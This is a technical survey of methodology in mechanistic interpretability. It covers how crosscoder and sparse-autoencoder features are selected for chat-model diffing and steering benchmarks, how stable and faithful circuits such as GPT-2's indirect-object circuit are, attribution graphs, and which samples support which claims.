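BatchTopK training has no L1 penalty, which removes the pressure that shortened weak base directions. Instead, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of inputs, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. This discourages latent decoupling, because a split pair uses two of the limited places instead of the one a shared feature would use.

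The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only features by the length rule, but most of them passed the Latent Scaling check. To compare lists of equal size, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that ranked highest by length. At every cut-off they tried, more of these features passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder.

They then tested whether the selected features accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the normal chat model's. On tokens 2 to 10 of a reply, using all the features reduced this divergence by 78% with either crosscoder. When the 3,176 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were ranked by length, the more chat-specific half reduced it by 50% and the other half by 6%.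 In the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked as less chat-specific did slightly better than the other half. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead identified a half that did almost as well as the best half from BatchTopK.

Both dictionaries missed much of the chat model's behaviour. Over full replies, all the features together removed 59% of the gap, and swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error removed slightly more. Ranking the features differently cannot recover information that is only in the error.

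The BatchTopK features were also easier to describe than the L1 features that failed the check. Some of the BatchTopK features respond to requests for harmful instructions, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. Minder and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but their automated scores covered all 3,176 features in each list. In the L1 list, the features with the worst Latent Scaling results had clearly lower scores, while scores in the BatchTopK list were about the same throughout.

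### Surface cues and distorted measures

Changing the ranking formula didn't help with the reasoning features, because the problem came from the texts being compared. Ma and colleagues tried two other measures of the difference between reasoning and ordinary text, and 95% and 96% of the top features still responded to inserted tokens. A better contrast would keep the vocabulary the same and vary only the reasoning. The passages Gemini wrote might be a starting point, since some use words typical of reasoning without any reasoning, and others contain reasoning without those words.

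Comparing the two models was a reasonable way to find chat-only features, but the L1 penalty made the length of the base direction a poor measure of what the base model contains. Changing the training method improved the selection, and so did measuring the base model directly.

The chat features depend on surface cues as well. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Here the cue seems to be part of the mechanism. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as those obtained with the best half of the features. The features also respond to more than the template tokens. One is active when the user asks how to build a bomb but not when the user insults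 French people, and another shows the opposite pattern, even though the same template tokens surround both messages.

Latent Scaling can also wrongly label a concept as chat-specific, because it checks the base model for the direction the chat model uses, and the base model may represent the same concept along a different direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

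Neither failure showed that the features researchers were looking for don't exist. With a better dictionary, Minder and colleagues found many chat-only features that passed their check. Ma and colleagues found no reasoning feature that passed their own check, but for most models they tested only about 100 of 16,384 features at a time, all from rankings that favour typical reasoning words. They also point out that one feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning itself, or that reasoning might be spread over many features.

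## Steering with features: a negative result that depended on selection

Templeton and colleagues' code-error feature made Claude 3 Sonnet report a bug in a correct program, so some SAE features can steer a model. Whether SAE features are a good steering method in general depends on the whole population of features. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about this, largely because they selected features differently.

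### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several other steering methods. The comparison covered two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were the automated labels that Neuronpedia, a public website, gives to features in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. Each concept therefore came with its own feature, and the researchers steered with it by adding its direction to the model's activations.

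A language model judged each steered answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it addressed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and scored the method on five others.

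The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't.

| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction per concept) | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
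| SAE, feature with the matching label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature that best detects the concept | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last row is the most informative about selection. Wu and colleagues used their 144 labelled examples per concept to find the feature that best separated passages with the concept from passages without it. Detection improved greatly, but steering got slightly worse.

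The benchmark measures the SAE and its labels together. Wu and colleagues say the labels lean towards individual tokens and at least partly explain the poor results. But the benchmark also favoured SAEs, because every concept on the list came from a feature. A list written by users would include concepts with no feature, such as the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary.

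### Features that detect and features that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had used many features that could never have worked. Some features mainly respond to a concept in the input, while others mainly make the model write about it. Arad et al. told the two kinds apart with the logit lens, which passes a feature's direction through the model's output layer to find the 20 tokens it promotes most, denoted $L$.

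The input score uses sentences that strongly activate the feature. If $T$ is the collection of tokens at which activation peaks, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } T \text{ that are also in } L}{\text{number of tokens in } T}$$

For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They took the highest-ranked token from $L$, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compared the result with an ordinary run:

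$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose a feature's list $L$ is mostly forms of "hair", and the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens. If none of 45 peak tokens is on the list, the input score is 0/45 = 0. In the ordinary run, the best-placed token on the list ranks 2,000th with a probability of 0.00002. Amplification moves "hair" to first place with a probability of 0.80. The output score is

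$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{250{,}000}\right)0.80 - \left(1 - \frac{2{,}000}{250{,}000}\right)0.00002 \approx 0.80$$

The rank makes almost no difference here, so the output score is roughly the increase in one token's probability.

A "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Suitable steering with it led the model to continue "She saw a" with a description of a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

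Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of both Gemma models. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and few features scored high on both. Those few tended to steer awkwardly. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

Removing features with output scores below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and raised the number of tokens from $L$ in the steered text. Removing the same number at random did not. This is partly built in, since the output score already measures whether amplification makes a token from $L$ likely. AxBench is a better test because its judge looks for the labelled concept. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

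| Result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the AxBench result. Relative to their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. The layer 20 improvement also depended on using the strictest of four cut-offs, since the other three gave scores between 0.325 and 0.373.

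Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. The order of averaging probably contributed too. AxBench combines the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers and then combined the averages. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction ($C=2$, $I=0$, $F=2$), and another does the opposite ($C=0$, $I=2$, $F=2$). Both score 0, so AxBench's method gives 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it was not used for the LoRA and ReFT-r1 figures, which came straight from AxBench.

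Filtering also changes which concepts count toward the SAE's average. Each concept has one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept, while the other methods' averages still cover the whole list. If four of ten concepts have features that score 0.6 and the other six have features that score 0.1, filtering out the six raises the average from 0.30 to 0.60, although no feature steers any better. If the six dropped concepts count as failures and score 0, the average is 0.24.

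### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

If detecting a concept and producing it are different tasks, an SAE with well-described features may be no better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they sampled 100 random features and calculated their average automated interpretability score and average AxBench steering score.

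They measured the link with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable SAE also steers better. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token ($\tau$ = 0.54), and absent among those with 520 or more.

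This correlation compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one from the same dictionary. Wang and colleagues tested that by steering with only the most interpretable 10% of features. Compared with using all the features, the steering score fell by 35% in Gemma-2-2B and 19% in Gemma-2-9B, and rose by 10% in Qwen-2.5-3B. Choosing features by their explanation scores therefore seems a poor way to find ones that steer.

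### Delta Token Confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed selecting features by how much they change the model's certainty about the next token. Their rule, Delta Token Confidence, amplifies one feature after a neutral prompt and compares the probability of the most likely next token before and after:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\text{after}} + \log p_{\text{before}}$$

If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, $\Delta C$ is about −1.5, and if it falls to 0.05, $\Delta C$ is about +1.4. Despite the name, a negative value means more confidence. Unlike the output score, the rule does not depend on which token became more likely, so it selects features with large effects whether or not those effects match the features' labels.

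| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over output-score selection, but the scores in the table work out to improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models, or about 30% on average. The 52.52 is a difference in percentage points. For each model, Wang and colleagues calculated how much each selection rule improved on using all the features. For Gemma-2-2B, the improvement was 146.28% with Delta Token Confidence and 74.87% with the output score. The difference between the two rules, averaged over the three models, is exactly 52.52. Delta Token Confidence scored higher than the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, but in Gemma-2-9B's Gated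 SAEs it scored 0.143 against the output score's 0.389.

Some of the gain over unselected features is probably luck. For each SAE, the researchers formed sets of one or more features from both ends of the ranking, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. Suppose ten sets each have a true score of 0.14, and the measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best measured score would then be about 0.29 on average. The real sets overlapped, which reduces this effect, but only a fresh test of the chosen features could show how large the effect was.

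After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering nearly disappeared, with $\tau$ at 0.08 and a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the features that steer best. However, their comparison still averages interpretability over the SAE's 100 random features, while the steering score comes from the few selected ones. One would expect a weaker correlation when the two measures describe different features and one comes from a small, noisy set. Testing the conclusion would require interpretability scores for the selected features themselves.

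The paper also says that the correlation can become negative. In the first version, from October 2025, the overall correlation was −0.07, but this was between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. An SAE that steers well before selection has a larger starting score to divide by, so its percentage gain tends to be smaller. The 2026 version uses the steering score itself. Some subgroups still have negative correlations, but none is statistically significant.

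### Starting from the labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, started with labels that people had written and looked for features that fitted them, rather than starting with features and using their automated labels. The labels were tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball".

For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then measured how well a high share predicted each tag, using an F1 score adjusted for how common the tag was. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, choosing a strength for each one and scoring it on held-out instructions.

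On several forums, the average came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though prompting was still better. When the "alcohol" feature was amplified and the user asked for "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly, a response that scored 1.5. With the "China" feature amplified, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0.

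As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so a more generous procedure alone doesn't explain Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores. They tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and it also worked in layer 17, which they had kept out of the tuning.

Both the selection and the new labels seem to have helped. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels. Prompting also improved with the Stack Exchange tags, probably because "baseball" is an easier request than a typical automated label. On the concept rating alone, SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting, so easier labels don't explain the whole improvement.

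Removing the output-score filter made little difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' view that activations predict steering poorly. Selecting features by detection had also failed in AxBench. However, Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and drop the other tags. An exceptionally good match may indicate that the SAE has a clean direction for a concept, even if the best available match for an arbitrary concept often doesn't. The result may not generalise to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

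### How much of the negative result was reversed

Selection gave the SAEs different advantages in each paper. Arad and colleagues gave the SAEs no extra data, because the output score needs no labelled examples, but they let the SAEs skip concepts that the other methods had to attempt. Wang and colleagues used steering results to choose the final set of features. Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels, which is fair in itself because LoRA and ReFT-r1 also learn from labelled examples, but they didn't train LoRA on the Stack Exchange concepts. Their SAE scores are for concepts chosen because a feature matched them well, while the LoRA score is for AxBench's original list. LoRA might well score higher on the easier concepts, as prompting did.

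AxBench and the later papers also make different claims. AxBench measured how well an SAE steers towards a concept that someone else has chosen, and its result for features picked by their automated labels still stands. The later papers show that some features steer much better than the average feature, and that measuring a feature's effect on the output can help to find them. This is useful to someone who can choose among many features, but less so to someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept, because the filter may remove the feature for that concept.

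A fair comparison would fix the list of concepts before anyone looks at the SAE, and give every method the same labelled examples, instructions, judge and scoring formula. Researchers could search the SAE's whole dictionary for each concept, using the training examples to test what each candidate feature makes the model write. Concepts without a usable feature would stay in the average. Researchers could also report how many concepts have a usable feature and how well those features steer, if they score LoRA and prompting on the same subset of concepts.

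Such a test would still not measure one possible advantage of SAEs. As Wu and colleagues note, supervised methods need the concept to be specified in advance, whereas an SAE can find directions that nobody thought to look for. Measuring that advantage would take a benchmark that counts how many useful concepts a method finds without being given a list of them.

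## Circuits: the choice of tasks, prompts and components

Researchers can steer a model by changing a single feature, but its ordinary answers depend on circuits, which are groups of connected units that together produce a behaviour. They draw a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. To test a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

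Before reporting a circuit, researchers have to choose a task, a set of prompts to represent it, and a threshold for how much a component must matter to be included. Changing any of these choices can produce a different circuit from the same model.

### The indirect object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They examined how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm can solve it: find the names, discard any repeated name, and output the remaining one.

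The researchers made the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's raw score was higher by 3.56 on average.

To find the components involved, Wang and colleagues compared each prompt with an "ABC" version with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They replaced a head's activation with its value on the ABC version and measured how much the lead fell. They started with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards.

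The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers set all the other heads to their average activations on ABC prompts, the lead was still 87% of the full model's. Because ABC prompts also end where a name should come next, those averages still carried that information. The circuit therefore explains how the model picks the right name, but not how it determines that a name should come next.

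The circuit is also incomplete. Ablating all the name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. Wang and colleagues added eight backup heads to the circuit, then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest difference they found was 3.09, almost as large as the original lead.

Many later studies reuse the task for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) cites its single-token answer, the controlled variation in its templates, and the earlier findings available for comparison. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested circuit discovery on a fairly broad sample of six model families, but on only two tasks, this one and "greater-than", in which the model has to complete a year with a later one.

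### Prompts that should break the algorithm

The original templates never repeat the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated it, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated the subject instead didn't raise the error rate, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit itself on such prompts. Its "DoubleIO" prompts insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names are then repeated, so the algorithm would discard both. "TripleIO" prompts mention Mary a third time. Faithfulness here is the circuit's lead divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

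| | Original prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's lead | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Circuit's lead | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 1.29 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the whole model on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", because no other token mattered much in the templates used to find it. The ablation used to test the circuit cuts every other path, including the one from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore can't detect that Mary is repeated too, and always suppresses John. The full model has that information, which makes its choice harder.

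The researchers then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits used all the same heads and added connections from the extra words. Their connections overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The list of heads therefore generalised well, but the original set of connections was too narrow. Both variants only add short sentences to the original prompt, so these results don't show whether the heads would handle a very different sentence.

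Even the original prompts fall into two groups, those that name the indirect object first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave") and those that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by template. A sample stratified by name order would therefore be more informative than one with more templates.

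The choice of contrasting prompts also affects which heads rank highly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines a different contrast, based on symmetric token replacement. Ranking heads by their effects under that contrast would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect repetition, out of the top 26. Under the ABC contrast, one of these heads ranks second.

### How the ablation changes the score

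In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit and the task fixed and varied the ablation method. They ablated either whole heads or individual connections, replaced activations with either an average over ABC prompts or the values from a single ABC prompt, and either followed or ignored the circuit's token positions.

The original method gave 87%, but some alternatives gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating heads, and ignoring token positions gave lower ones. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as specific connections at specific positions, and the method that best matches that description had a median score well over 100%.

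The order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues divided the average leads, which here gives 1.65 / 2.05, or about 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average about 188%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit and the model differ.

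Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero deletes that information and breaks the algorithm, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the first test. Automatic methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same type of ablation as the methods.

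A faithfulness score is meaningful only alongside the ablation method used to compute it. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation is appropriate if it should include only the choice between names.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Each connection has an average effect over all the prompts the task could include. Researchers estimate this average from a limited dataset, then apply a cut-off to decide which connections to keep.

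They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement and greater-than. They varied the prompts in three ways:

- For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all.
- They generated new datasets with the same kind of prompt.
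- They paraphrased the prompts, except for subject–verb agreement.

They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
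| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.8 means that they share about 89%. The bootstrap changed circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because in theory both should disturb an average by about the same amount. Some other difference between the experiments, such as dataset size, may be responsible. The paraphrase row covers only two of the three tasks, so its low error isn't directly comparable with the others.

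Part of the instability comes from real variation between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean, so this variation alone need not be a problem. But the faster gradient-based estimates that most studies use were noisier, and connections close to the cut-off can easily enter or leave the circuit. The researchers acknowledge that a stable core might remain while the less important connections change.

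The search settings had an even larger effect. For the indirect object task in the chat version of Llama, one method returned nine edges and another returned six, with only one edge in common (a Jaccard index of 0.071). But all seven circuits in that comparison fit the model poorly, disagreeing with it on 69% to 82% of prompts. Circuits that fit well might agree with one another more.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting how much the circuits and their errors vary. They also recommend reporting how the result changes with the settings and the contrasting prompts. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

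### Several circuits for one task

A stable circuit can still misrepresent how a model does a task if the prompts cover only part of the task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) introduce a method that substantially reduces how much the discovered circuit varies between samples of the same kind of prompt. Variation from rephrasing has a different cause, which is that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. The researchers argue that it may be hard to find one circuit that covers a whole task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

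In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the prompts more systematically. They built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, then found a circuit for each variant. In three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants to see whether the circuit from one still worked on the other. They counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise in the test.

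| Task | Pairs | Works both ways | Works one way | Fails both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the entity binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in one of them. In one model, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

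Overall, 32% of pairs worked in both directions. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so that figure mostly reflects that task. Giving each task equal weight raises it to about 50%. Neither figure is an estimate for tasks in general, because the researchers chose four tasks that earlier circuit studies had used.

This is less encouraging than the DoubleIO result, but the two studies compared different things. Nainani and colleagues found that new circuits reused the same heads, while Rai and colleagues tested whether an old circuit's connections were enough. Rai and colleagues' test also counts only a loss of faithfulness, so it would not detect a circuit that outperforms the model, as the original circuit did on TripleIO prompts.

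High faithfulness doesn't show that the prompts share one mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in one dataset. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from the mixture combined parts of both and scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for every group. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly warns that treating one circuit as "the" circuit for a task can lead researchers to overlook equally valid ones.

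### Features in circuits and features drawn at random

Choosing units for their role in a task also affects how interpretable they look. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Some units were chosen at random. The others were the 30 with the largest estimated effects on either subject–verb agreement or a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography.

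| How the units were chosen | Features | Neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 | 20.2 |
| Effect on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
| Effect on the profession classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 | 45.5 |

The features important to the profession classifier scored almost 29 points higher than random features, while the neurons important to it scored about the same as random neurons. Someone who compared only the units from this task would therefore find that features' advantage over neurons was more than twice as large as in a random sample. Some of the neurons were coordinates with no nonlinearity, and Arora and colleagues noted that there is less reason to expect such coordinates to be individually meaningful.

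The size of the selection effect depends on the task. Many features in the profession circuit detect gendered names and pronouns, and a few detect words about nursing or academia. These features are all easy to name. Features for verb agreement are more grammatical, and Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often looked for a shared topic and missed the grammar. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have given different scores.

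The threshold is also a compromise between circuit size and coverage. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of units manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes, which they could label by hand, but its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning that it accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

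### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds each attribution graph from a single prompt instead of a task. It replaces the model's feed-forward neurons with features trained to imitate them. The graph shows which features were active on the prompt and how they affected one another and the answer. Researchers prune the graph, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features' activations in the original model.

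*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a group of features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published some of these successes, which they call "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They tried to run the follow-up experiments only after choosing the cases, which reduces the risk that they kept an explanation because its experiments had worked. The one-quarter figure is rough and subjective, and it covers prompts they had picked, so it doesn't estimate the success rate in everyday use.

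Success also varied within a topic. In one example, the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the line of a poem that ended with that word. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement features may have missed the plan. Readers can't tell which from a published example, because it comes from the half in which the method found planning features.

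Lindsey and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion for safety. If their method found no problem in a model, they say, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. An invented example shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and the method would detect it a quarter of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still

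$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 16\%$$

Automation makes it feasible to study many more prompts. Grouping the features in one graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do it for about five cents per heavily pruned graph. On 100 questions about capitals, like the one about Dallas, their method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times, though the circuit for this task was already well known. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

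They also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, after filtering out those with very predictable next words. A language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed ten of them and found two interesting. They were searching for good examples, so neither two in ten nor two in a thousand is an estimate of how often the method gives insight. Reviewing a random 100 of the 1,000 graphs would give such an estimate for this kind of text.

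*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts instead from questions that models got wrong on three standard benchmarks. It covers 57 clean failures and analyzes graphs for 23 of them in detail. The graphs showed some regularities, such as which layers mattered most, but the failures did not fall into clearly separate types. Benchmark failures are closer to a practical concern than made-up sentences are, but selecting only clean cases probably leaves out some of the most confusing ones.

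### From one circuit to models in general

Researchers did not need to pick the indirect object task at random, because a claim about how GPT-2 small completes these sentences requires a good sample of the sentences and a clear ablation method, but no sample of other tasks. Wang and colleagues compare such cases to model organisms in biology, which have led to discoveries that apply well beyond one species. The comparison is reasonable when the cases are used to suggest what to look for elsewhere. For example, they found heads that make the correct answer less likely, and early results suggested that such heads are active in other tasks too.

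A claim that language models are made of circuits like this one needs evidence from a sample of behaviours. The indirect object task can't count as typical, because the researchers chose it partly for its simple algorithm. Adding more tasks chosen for the same reasons wouldn't help much.

Marks and colleagues came closer to sampling behaviours. They grouped passages of ordinary text by the model's internal state and automatically found circuits for thousands of the groups. They kept only passages where the model gave the correct next token a probability of at least 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment, and excluded those where it could copy a word pair from earlier in the text. The circuits therefore represent confident, correct predictions. Shilov and colleagues sampled more broadly, using ten million varied prompts. Neither study shows what share of a model's behaviours have circuits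 that people can understand, because that would also require interpreting a random sample of the circuits.

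## Which samples support which claims

One well-tested unit can show that a kind of unit exists. A few hundred randomly chosen units can show how common that kind is, but ruling it out takes thousands. Units chosen for their high scores need extra checks, because choosing them this way makes them look better than they are.

### Existence claims

An existence claim can rest on a hand-picked unit, such as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, if the tests are good.

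Finding a circuit for a behaviour does not show that it is the only one, so calling it "the circuit" claims too much. Joshi and colleagues list this step from existence to uniqueness among the common gaps between claims and evidence. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them, and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the experiments showed. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, not unreliable experiments.

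### Claims about a share

To estimate what share of units pass a test to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs a random sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

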